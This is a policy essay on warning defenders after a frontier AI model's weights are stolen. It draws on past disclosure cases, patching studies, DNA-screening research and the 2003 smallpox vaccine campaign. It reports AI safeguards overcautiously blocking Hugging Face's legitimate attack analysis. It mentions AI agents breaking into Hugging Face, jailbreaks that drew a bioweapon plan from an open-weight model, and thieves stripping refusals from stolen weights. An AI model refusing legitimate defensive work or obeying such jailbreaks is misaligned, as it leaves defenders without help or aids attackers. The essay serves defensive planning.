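EternalBlue, the tool stolen from the NSA, used a flaw in Windows to break into computers. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools. Officials decided the NSA should alert the software makers, partly because the tools had lost much of their intelligence value, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers in at least 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

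So computer owners had about two months to install the fix. The Department of Homeland Security also ran what an official called an "aggressive awareness campaign" to persuade companies to install it, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). But a former Pentagon cybersecurity official complained that nobody senior had told the world how serious the flaw was. The secrecy also confused experts. When the tools appeared in April, many researchers thought the tools worked against fully updated computers, because their own test machines lacked the March fixes, according to a widely read security account that Fortune (2017) quoted.

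A blunter warning in March might have helped, but probably not enough. From mid-April anyone could read that a working NSA tool was on the internet, yet four weeks later many organisations still hadn't installed the fix.

Telling Microsoft did much more good. Schneier (2017) argued in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* that the NSA's warning prevented a "true disaster", because the fix came out before the tool did. One private warning protected everyone who kept Windows up to date, whether or not they had heard of the theft. Critics of the NSA asked what would have happened if Microsoft had had no fix ready, and defenders would normally have none after a theft of weights.

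### RSA's partial notice

RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing number for the user to type in along with a password. On 17 March 2011 its chairman, Art Coviello, told customers that hackers had taken information about the product. RSA was "confident that the information extracted does not enable a successful direct attack", as Finextra reported, though it conceded that the theft could weaken SecurID in a broader attack. RSA would not say exactly what the hackers had taken, according to eWeek.

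About ten weeks later, attackers used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor. RSA confirmed this on 2 June and offered new tokens to customers "focused on protecting intellectual property and corporate networks", according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Lockheed reportedly lost no information. In a statement quoted in Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*, it credited its "early actions" to replace its tokens and add security. Northrop Grumman, another contractor, suspended all remote access to its network amid rumours of similar attacks.

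RSA's customers therefore had a prompt public warning but couldn't easily tell whether they needed to replace thousands of tokens. Carr (2011), in *Breach of Trust*, criticised how RSA's five statements dealt with what the hackers took, how much they took, and who was affected. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), thought the incident showed why it is dangerous for such companies not to be open. IEEE Spectrum described Coviello's June letter as an attempt to calm angry customers.

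An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by announcing that someone had accessed "information related to" its model. A hospital can't decide whether to spend money in response without knowing roughly what the model can do and whether the thief has a working copy.

### What people do with a direct warning

The clearest measurement comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014 and drew wide attention. On 24 April researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They excluded devices that owners probably couldn't fix, such as built-in controllers, and collected about 4,600 contact addresses for the rest. They emailed a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May.

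| | Emailed on 28 April | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Had begun repairs after one day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Had begun repairs after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

Direct emails therefore increased the number of contacts who began repairs in the first eight days by nearly half. But about 60% of the people who received one had made no repairs that the researchers could detect by then, even though fixing a single machine was enough to count. Once the second group had also been emailed, the share of contacts who had begun repairs levelled off at around 57% in both groups, which means much of the benefit was that repairs began sooner.

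Seventeen contacts answered a survey, and all of them had already known about Heartbleed. Machines usually remained vulnerable because someone else controlled them or because the organisation's own checks had missed them. The warning email probably helped because it listed the recipient's vulnerable machines. News of a stolen model contains no such list, so it might well have a smaller effect.

Heartbleed also required a second, more awkward repair. Attackers might have copied the secret keys behind a website's certificate, the digital credential that proves its identity, so owners needed to replace the certificate as well as the software. Replacing a certificate is much less work than splitting up a hospital's network, yet only 10% of the popular websites known to have been vulnerable did it within a month, and 14% of those reused the old key, which defeated the purpose.

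### Who sends the warning, and what it contains

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested different kinds of warning on thousands of network operators in *You've Got Vulnerability*. The problems they warned about included industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. They sent messages straight to the operator, to the national response team in the operator's country, or to the American team to pass on. They also compared short messages, short messages with a link, and detailed ones.

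Detailed messages sent straight to the operator worked best. About 11% more of the contacts who received them took action than in a comparison group. Most recipients still did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines, and repeat messages made no difference. If this holds for stolen weights, a notice relayed from a coordinator through an industry centre to a hospital could be much less effective than one sent directly, and the message itself should include the instructions.

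Many warnings never arrive. In another experiment from 2016, researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, and only 2,064 (5.8%) got through. About 40% of owners who read the report fixed the problem. *Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes a later trial on more than 24,000 domains to find out why most systems stay unpatched after a warning. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that finding reliable addresses for everyone affected is still a problem. ISACs have an advantage here because they already know whom to contact at each member organisation.

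People seem to respond more when they have already been hurt. Google's records for one year cover 760,935 cases in which attackers had taken over part of a website. Owners cleaned up over 75% of the time when Google messaged them directly, and 43% of the time when it only put a warning next to the site in its search results. The comparison wasn't random, since Google could message only owners who had registered with it, and they were probably more attentive than most. But a hospital told that a thief might attack somebody someday will presumably feel less urgency than the owner of a website that is already infecting visitors.

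Ordinary warnings had produced disappointing results, so Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied cutting off vulnerable machines until their owners fixed them. A cloud provider could sensibly do this to an abandoned server with a known flaw, without having to persuade anyone to fix it, but no one should do it to a system that holds a hospital's patient records.

### How quickly organisations fix flaws that attackers are using

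Since November 2021 CISA has kept a public list of software flaws that it knows attackers are exploiting. According to SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative*, by the time the list passed 1,000 entries CISA had found that federal agencies and other organisations enrolled with it fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Some of this difference would exist without the list, because flaws that attackers are exploiting attract attention anyway.

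Federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, but for most other organizations the list is only advice. Agencies cut the number of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more by 72%, while local governments and operators of critical infrastructure cut theirs by 31%. Agencies may simply have had more staff, but it seems likely that the order led to many fixes that advice alone would not have.

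More recent figures are less encouraging. The security company Qualys analysed over a billion repair records for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. In 2025, 35% of cases of listed flaws were still open 28 days after listing, up from 27% in 2024 (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). About 9% seemed to have no prospect of repair. Organisations were fixing more flaws than ever, but the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys sells tools for automating repairs and uses the figures to argue for automation, so its interpretation deserves some caution. *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), by Tenable, another contributor to the Verizon report, also described slower repairs and noted that attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a flaw.

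A warning to "patch faster" might therefore achieve very little, because these organisations are already behind and would have to take the extra hours from other work. Telling them which patches can wait would be more useful.

In June, CISA (2026) announced a directive that lets federal agencies defer less dangerous flaws, and noted that AI may leave defenders less time between a fix and an attack. CyberScoop reported that an agency has three days to fix a flaw if the system is open to the internet, attackers can fully automate the attack, the attack gives them control of the system, and someone is already exploiting the flaw.

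The theft of a strong hacking model could change which flaws meet the condition about automation. CISA could test the developer's copy, find which flaws the model can exploit unaided, and give those higher priority. CISA wouldn't have to mention the theft, so it could do this even while protecting an informant. But organisations outside the federal government might ignore the change if nobody explained the urgency.

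### When a warning names no flaw

CISA adds a flaw to its list only if there is a fix or another practical way to reduce the danger. A notice about stolen weights should meet the same standard. For most hospitals, the steps would be familiar ones, such as keeping offline backups and requiring a second proof of identity at login, and the theft would be a reason to take them that week.

A security chief who has asked for such work for two years might get the money once she can point to a specific threat. This benefit is plausible, but the experiments measured repairs to known flaws, so they can't show how large it would be. CISA could probably increase it by scanning each organisation's internet-facing systems and attaching the results to the notice, making it more like the Heartbleed email. Federal agencies already have to let CISA scan their systems, and other organisations could agree to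 it.

Defenders can also watch their networks more closely. They might review unusual logins every day instead of every week, keep records longer, and have someone on duty overnight who can disconnect a server. If the stolen model speeds up attacks, the person on duty needs permission to act without waiting for a manager.

Few organisations could keep up extra monitoring for long. Among websites in Google's records that attackers took over more than once, 53% got slower at cleaning up and 36% got faster. An alert that never ends would probably tire people in a similar way, although repeated infections aren't the same as repeated warnings. The notice should say when the extra monitoring can stop, perhaps when an equally capable open-weight model is released and the danger becomes permanent.

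### Using an equally strong model

A restricted release, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, can give defenders a head start, but a theft of the model's weights ends it. Defenders can still use the original model to look for flaws if they are given access.

Defenders who turn to the original model for help against a stolen copy may find that it refuses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified its attempts to analyze the attack as attempts to carry one out and blocked them, so it turned to open-weight models, CBS News reported. In a letter the following month, five senators wrote that Hugging Face had had to rely on a Chinese model (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A thief could remove such refusals from a stolen copy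 within days. Defenders would be at a serious disadvantage if their own model still refused, so developers should approve trusted investigators in advance and give them a version that will help analyze attacks.

The government could also cut off defenders' access to a model when they most need it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials later said the reason was a narrow method of getting round the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours, according to the senators. Selected partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Officials might want to issue a similar order after a theft, but the thief's copy would keep working while defenders, including those in allied countries, lost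 access to the original.

In a joint letter in July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued against banning open weights on the grounds that defenders need comparable models to "detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the related claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. After a theft, a developer can help defenders without releasing the weights by giving software makers access to the model through its own servers, where it can still watch for misuse. Giving more people access creates more ways for an outsider to get in, as the contractor's involvement in the Mythos Preview incident showed, but the added risk matters less once a thief has the weights.

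Software makers must also fix the flaws they find, and customers must install the fixes. Suppose software makers take three weeks to find and fix the worst flaws, and customers then install the fixes at the pace Qualys measured. Seven weeks after the warning, about a third of the fixes would still not be installed. If open-weight models catch up three months after the theft, most customers would have the fixes for roughly the last six weeks of that period, and a hospital that is slow to update might never have them. Companies that can update their customers' software automatically should therefore get access to the model first.

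### What cloud providers could look for

A cloud provider can act directly against the thief by closing an account that is running the stolen model, but finding that account is the hard part.

The developer could start by giving cloud providers a hash of the stolen files. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it lets a provider recognise an exact copy in its storage without having the weights itself. But changing even one weight changes the hash. Retraining the model to remove its refusals would change it, and so would encrypting the files, so this check would mostly catch careless thieves in the first few days.

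Providers could also look for customers whose chip use fits the model's size, but one copy may need only a single server. A server with eight recent chips, each with 190 gigabytes of memory, has about 1,500 gigabytes in total, enough for a terabyte of weights and some working data. Many honest customers rent servers like this to run open-weight models. A thief would stand out more if he rented hundreds of them to run many copies at once.

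Suppose 10,000 of a provider's customers rent a suitable server and one of them is the thief. A check that catches the thief 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag about 100 honest customers, so each flagged customer would have less than a 1% chance of being the thief. Running a second, independent check with the same error rates on the flagged customers would leave about one honest customer on the list, and the two checks together would catch the thief 81% of the time.

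The second check could be of customers' identities. Providers should call a new customer who pays with a stolen card, hides behind a shell company and immediately transfers a terabyte from an unknown server. They could also watch for attacks leaving their networks, although they might mistake security tests for attacks. In the weeks after the Heartbleed flaw was announced, two-thirds of the apparent attacks that researchers recorded came from two services that checked websites for it.

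Providers also have good reason not to read everything their customers store or compute, since hospitals and banks rent cloud servers too and would object to a search of their files. Providers would do better to begin with billing records, account details and network traffic, which they mostly have already, and look inside a particular account only with a court order or strong evidence.

If the thief sells access to the model over the internet, investigators can pose as buyers and ask questions to which the developer's own copy gives distinctive answers. They don't need to know where the model is running, so this could expose a seller who never rented a server. Retraining the stolen copy might weaken the resemblance, but some answers would probably still show it.

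A thief who owns suitable chips and keeps the model to himself avoids all of this. He has no provider to inspect his account, and his home internet company would see only ordinary encrypted traffic. Foreign intelligence services would normally be in this position. A wealthy criminal group could be too, since a single eight-chip server probably costs a few hundred thousand dollars, less than some ransoms. Other thieves might break into a company's servers and run the model there. The owner might then notice busy chips or a large electricity bill, so cloud providers could help by asking customers to check for work they didn't start.

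## Whether biosecurity bodies can act on a warning

A thief who runs a stolen model on his own chips can avoid cloud providers, but to make a biological weapon he still has to produce something physical. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes DNA orders as the best place to stop him. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or similar material, and only a few companies and countries can make complex genes.

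A warning would therefore be most useful to DNA companies, but other bodies could also respond. Its usefulness to them would depend largely on how long they would take to act and whether they would need to know which pathogen to expect, since a notice about a stolen model usually couldn't include that information.

| Body | Possible response | Time needed | Must it know the pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|
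| DNA companies | Check customers more strictly and search past orders | Days | No for customers, partly for past orders |
| DNA companies | Update screening software to catch new kinds of sequence | About ten months in one real case | It needs examples of what to catch |
| Laboratories and their suppliers | Question unusual orders and check who has access to dangerous samples | Days to weeks | No, but it would help |
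| Public-health agencies | Ask doctors to report strange illnesses, and test more samples | Days for an alert, months for a new test | No for an alert, yes for most tests |
| Governments | Review stocks of vaccines and drugs | Weeks to review, months or years to fill a gap | Yes |

Apart from the ten months, these times are rough estimates.

DNA companies could act fastest. Within days, a company could start calling the institutions that new customers claim to work for. It could also hold more borderline orders for a person to review. Suppose it gets 10,000 orders a week and normally holds 1% of them. Holding 3% would add 200 reviews a week. Its staff could perhaps manage that for a month or two, but honest researchers would wait longer for their DNA.

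The warning would have to come quickly, because customers in many places can get short pieces of DNA within 24 hours and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). If the developer reports a theft three months late, the thief may already have the DNA he needs, and DNA synthesis companies can only look for him in their records.

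Suppliers of equipment and chemicals have a harder job, because thousands of legitimate laboratories buy the same products. Public-health agencies can ask doctors to report unusual clusters of illness without naming a germ, but a deliberate release may not look unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that the chikungunya virus circulates naturally, so investigators would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary outbreak. Knowing that a model had been stolen might at least lead investigators to consider an attack sooner.

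Stockpiles depend most on knowing the pathogen. The United States has held more than 290 million doses of smallpox vaccine, according to *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis*, but they would not protect against chikungunya.

### How researchers fixed a hole in DNA screening

The best example of a restricted warning in this field began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted to know whether AI could disguise a known toxin. Most DNA screening software compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Horvitz and Wittmann used open-source AI tools to design thousands of variants of the poison ricin that kept its structure but had different sequences, then tested the variants on the screening systems of two large DNA companies. Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape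 DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% went undetected.

Horvitz brought a paper about this to a workshop in October 2023. The National Security Council's biosecurity lead advised him not to distribute it, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025).

The researchers instead formed a small group with DNA companies and makers of screening software, and borrowed methods that computer emergency teams use to handle software flaws. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that Jake Beal, who worked for one of the software makers, asked whom they could safely tell. They decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. The group worked discreetly for ten months and distributed a patch to DNA companies worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. *Science*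 published the full paper on 2 October 2025, about two years after the workshop.

The larger test used roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Before the patches, one screening tool missed more than three-quarters of the potential toxins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that, after the patches, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. The improvement was clearly large, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is for a single tool and the second is an average over a selected set of designs. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

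The researchers published their methods and results but withheld the most sensitive data, including the sequences of potential toxins. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), scientists who want the withheld data must apply to a neutral third party, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science.

This worked for much the same reason as the NSA's warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue. A few recipients could fix the problem for everyone else. They also had a specific flaw to work on and thousands of examples to test.

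A notice that someone has stolen a model would give them neither. The developer could help by using its own copy with existing biological design tools to try to get dangerous designs past the screening software, then sending any that got through to the software's makers. The developer needs to test the model with these tools as well as alone. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents and biological tools may together have abilities that nobody notices when testing them separately.

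Ten months would be too long to wait if open-weight models caught up in five. A team that already had the contacts, secure computers and agreed rules could probably work faster. The developer could also start the tests before it released the model, which would leave a thief fewer unfixed weaknesses to exploit.

### What the patched software may miss

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by the same team, tested whether someone could get past the patched software by ordering a redesigned gene in pieces. The team cut 5,505 sequences, nearly all of them AI redesigns of harmful proteins, into fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Without further changes, two of the four tools reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. A third missed many dangerous fragments and the fourth raised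 too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

The software still depends on some resemblance to a known threat, so it detects fewer designs as they share less of their sequence with the original. Wittmann and colleagues think current tools would miss working designs that share very little, but that today's design models seem largely unable to produce them. Developers are working on software that would predict what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known threats, but none of it is ready for use.

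Customer checks partly make up for these gaps. Suppose each redesigned toxin has a 3% chance of getting through, independently of the others. Someone who orders ten has about a 26% chance of receiving at least one, but the software will almost certainly flag some of the rest. A company that investigates the customer, and doesn't just refuse the flagged order, could then find the one it missed. Customer checks are also the part of screening that a company can tighten fastest after a theft, and they work against a pathogen that isn't on any list.

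### Who has to screen

DNA companies started screening largely by choice. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced common standards in 2009, and the US health department issued recommendations in 2010.

The White House science office went further in 2024 with a framework that asked companies to screen orders of 200 nucleotides or more, and of 50 or more by October 2026. The framework relied on federal research funding, telling laboratories that received it to buy from companies that screen, so a company that sold only to private customers could ignore it.

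In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework for gene synthesis screening. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Weathers (2025) welcomed the order as a way to keep dangerous genetic material from bad actors. But Wittmann and colleagues still used the 2024 framework as their American benchmark in July 2026, which suggests that no replacement had become established by then.

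Britain, New Zealand and the European Union have also put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, published in April 2026. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* notes that the cost and complexity of regulation have deterred international action. It describes a free automated system, offered partly so that countries can require screening without putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

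The gaps in the law limit what a warning can achieve. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial DNA providers would have to screen their orders for the risk to fall meaningfully. A warning about a theft lets companies that already screen check their customers more strictly, but a thief would prefer to buy from companies that have no checks to tighten. IFP adds that partial coverage works better when attackers don't know which companies screen, so a coordinator that warns DNA companies shouldn't publish a list of those that responded.

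### The smallpox campaign of 2003

After the attacks of September and October 2001, the US government worried that terrorists might release smallpox. It decided to vaccinate health workers in advance so that they could safely treat the first patients. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 volunteers in 30 days, and then up to 10 million more health and emergency workers.

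Only one state began vaccinating on the campaign's first day, 24 January 2003. Ten weeks later, the campaign had reached about 6% of its first target, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. It nearly stopped at about 40,000 people, or 8% of that target.

Several things put volunteers off:

- **Side effects.** Reports of heart inflammation and heart attacks followed the first vaccinations. By 28 March doctors had recorded seven heart attacks among people who had received the vaccine, three of them fatal, according to Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues (2004), in *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947*. These figures don't prove that the vaccine caused them.
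- **Late compensation.** The government proposed paying people injured by the vaccine only in March, as PBS (2003) reported, and Congress passed a plan in April.
- **Confusing advice.** CDC documents disagreed about which asthma patients should avoid the vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *GAO*.
- **A weak explanation.** An expert panel later concluded that the CDC had never made a case for the campaign, as the headline of Relias Media's *IOM* put it.

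The CDC's director told the Senate that 74 training sessions had reached 1.8 million health workers, according to *Smallpox more fear of vaccine than of attack*. Most of them evidently heard the message and decided against the smallpox vaccine, so poor publicity wasn't the main problem.

They may have been right. In *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, Meltzer (2003) calculated when the vaccine's dangers were worth accepting. If there was a one-in-ten chance of an attack that initially infected 1,000 people in a population of 280 million, each person's chance of being among them was about one in 2.8 million, which was lower than the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine. Health workers faced more danger because they might treat infected patients. But in Meltzer's model, vaccination made sense for them only if their chance of meeting an infectious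 patient was above 1% and the chance of an attack of that size was above one in 1,000. Officials had given them little basis for estimating either probability.

More people got vaccinated against smallpox when the danger was obvious or they had less choice. New York vaccinated more than six million people during an outbreak in April 1947. The armed forces, which could order personnel to be vaccinated, had vaccinated more than 500,000 of them by October 2003, according to *Smallpox Vaccination*.

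A warning about a stolen model would be harder to act on in some ways. Smallpox was a known disease with an existing vaccine, whereas officials might not know what the thief was working on, if anything. But most responses to a theft would be much less unpleasant than the smallpox vaccine, which carried a risk of heart attack. A DNA company that calls a customer's employer, for example, risks annoying the customer. The smallpox campaign is therefore mainly evidence against asking people to take personal risks because of a threat that officials can't describe.

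### How much a stolen model would help

The best public experiment on AI help in the laboratory found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 that gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques similar to those for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The researchers had turned off the models' safety filters, so the first group had roughly the help that a thief would get.

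Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign of an advantage on its main measure. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could have been due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

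So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is reassuring about beginners with mid-2025 models, but it is weak evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models a thief would want now. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

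Developers have since become less confident. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For today's models, it wrote that "we cannot make that same assurance", as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic was admitting uncertainty, not reporting that the models can help someone build a weapon.

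### What Anthropic found on its own service

The five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic described look quite different from the trial. The users were mostly professional scientists, many with links to state institutions, and their work could have led to medicines as well as weapons.

In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Civilian scientists appeared to be behind it, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that hid its users' locations and, when Claude refused a question, sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

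Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters on stronger models kept this person on weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, a user with a stronger model, Opus 5, took about an hour to produce an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the filters let most of that work through. Anthropic had designed the filters to stop beginners from making known weapons, not to judge an expert's intentions.

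Anthropic said these cases didn't show that Claude was about to contribute to a biological attack. In a 30-day search for activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, said it was imperative to deny such capable models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. A theft of the weights could permanently undo that restriction.

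A warning to DNA companies would do little to stop a state programme. Its scientists would often be real researchers at real institutions with a plausible reason for every order, and a government could make its own DNA. The companies have a better chance of stopping a small group with no laboratory, which has to buy DNA from suppliers that don't know it and invent a reason for the order.

### What has to be in place before a theft

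Most biological defences take too long to build after a warning, and most are needed even if no weights are stolen, because open-weight models are already available without their safeguards. When the security company Mindgard got round the restrictions on Kimi 2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, the model offered "a detailed plan for a bioweapon attack using AI-designed pathogens", CBS News reported. Such a plan may well be useless, but the next model's might work, so DNA companies can't wait for a theft before they prepare.

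In June Anthropic (2026) asked governments to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out, whatever model the attacker uses. CFG's *Beyond the binary* similarly argues for preparing society before developers release powerful open-weight models. For biology, this would mean that nearly all DNA companies screen their orders, that the screening software is regularly tested against new models, and that laboratories can quickly identify an unfamiliar germ.

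A confidential warning would still be worth sending, because these defences work better when the people running them know to step them up. DNA companies could search recent orders and check new customers more strictly for a month or two. Public-health laboratories could examine strange samples sooner, and the makers of screening software could ask the AI developer for urgent tests. The warning would need to reach perhaps a few dozen recipients at first, none of whom would have to tell the public. Doctors and hospitals should get a wider alert when investigators can name a pathogen or describe the illness to look for.

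## Whether a public announcement draws more attackers

Criminals as well as defenders will read any public notice that someone has stolen a powerful hacking model. Opponents of public notice fear that it would attract attackers who might otherwise never have thought of using such a model.

### Drawing attention to a known danger

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used the term "attention hazard" for the risk created by drawing attention to dangerous ideas or data that are already known. He reasoned that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If defenders keep discussing one of them, they narrow the attacker's search.

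Publishing a model's weights would create a data hazard, meaning that people could use the data itself to do harm. Announcing that the weights were stolen doesn't give anyone the weights, so any harm would have to come from giving attackers the idea of stealing weights or drawing their attention to it.

How much harm a public announcement does depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that defenders can share easily discovered information widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know it already. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an obvious idea can be risky, since many of them would never have thought of it. A foreign intelligence service already knows that weights are worth stealing. An announcement might give a small-time fraudster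 the idea, but he would still have to find a copy of the weights and the chips to run them.

### What might follow an announcement

An announcement that weights had been stolen might lead other thieves to conclude that they could beat a leading developer's security too. Bostrom points out that merely showing that something is possible can help others succeed at it, and the first confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights would show that such a theft is possible. But thieves are already trying without an announcement to inspire them. In May 2026 attackers ran a sustained campaign against METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to try to reach frontier models, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). Two months earlier, somebody had stolen one of METR's access keys and used up about $600,000 of credits.

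A public announcement might also lead people to look for a copy to buy. This would matter most if a criminal group had the weights, because more buyers would raise the price and give the group more reason to sell. Fraudsters would probably offer fakes too, which would make a real copy harder to find.

A careless notice could also draw attention to a particular ability. If a developer announced that its stolen model was especially good at breaking into hospital drug pumps, criminals without the stolen copy could try the same thing with models they had downloaded for free.

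Finally, an announcement without practical advice might only cause alarm. *Data hazards in synthetic biology* describes a set of warning labels for research projects and acknowledges a similar problem, that the labels could do more harm than good if nobody takes precautions as a result.

### The rise in attacks after software flaws become public

The best numbers on how attackers respond to publicity come from software. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) report that data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products revealed 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they targeted fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more variants of malicious files exploiting the flaws appeared each day. Bilge and Dumitras put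 the increase in attacks at up to 100,000 times.

Part of this increase may come from how Bilge and Dumitras counted. They started from malicious files that Symantec's software had learned to recognise, so they probably missed some early attacks. A critic on a mailing list run by the security company Immunity (2016) wrote that nobody could remove the "massive observer bias" from such data. Attackers can also repackage one program as many slightly different files, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this alone explains such a large rise.

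Even if the figures are right, they don't show that a theft notice would have a similar effect. Bilge and Dumitras think the main cause was attackers reusing exploits that others had already shown to work. Once a flaw is public, a criminal can read a description of it, study the fix or get a program that exploits it, but a notice that a model's weights were stolen gives criminals nothing to copy.

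The comparison does apply to how the thief got in. If he used a flaw in server software that other developers also run, publishing the details could help the next thief. Exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure for 42% of the other flaws that Bilge and Dumitras tracked. A developer should therefore warn its competitors privately and leave the method out of any public notice until they have had time to fix the flaw.

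### What al-Qaeda learned from its enemies' warnings

Public concern has encouraged interest in a weapon in at least one documented case. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to his colleague Atif that their group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly warning how easy they were to make. The two men started a programme the following month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

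Zawahiri may have exaggerated how much the warnings influenced his group. Harmouch (2026) describes acquiring such weapons as a longstanding al-Qaeda ambition, which bin Laden called a "Muslim religious duty". The message is still good evidence that a group already looking for ways to kill people paid attention to what its enemies feared.

Zawahiri became interested in the weapons because he had heard they were easy to make. A notice that someone has stolen an AI model need not include any such claim. Later comments from officials and experts are probably a bigger worry, because one of them may well tell a reporter that anyone with the model could start a pandemic. That would be much closer to what Zawahiri had heard, and it might not be true.

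### The LLaMA leak

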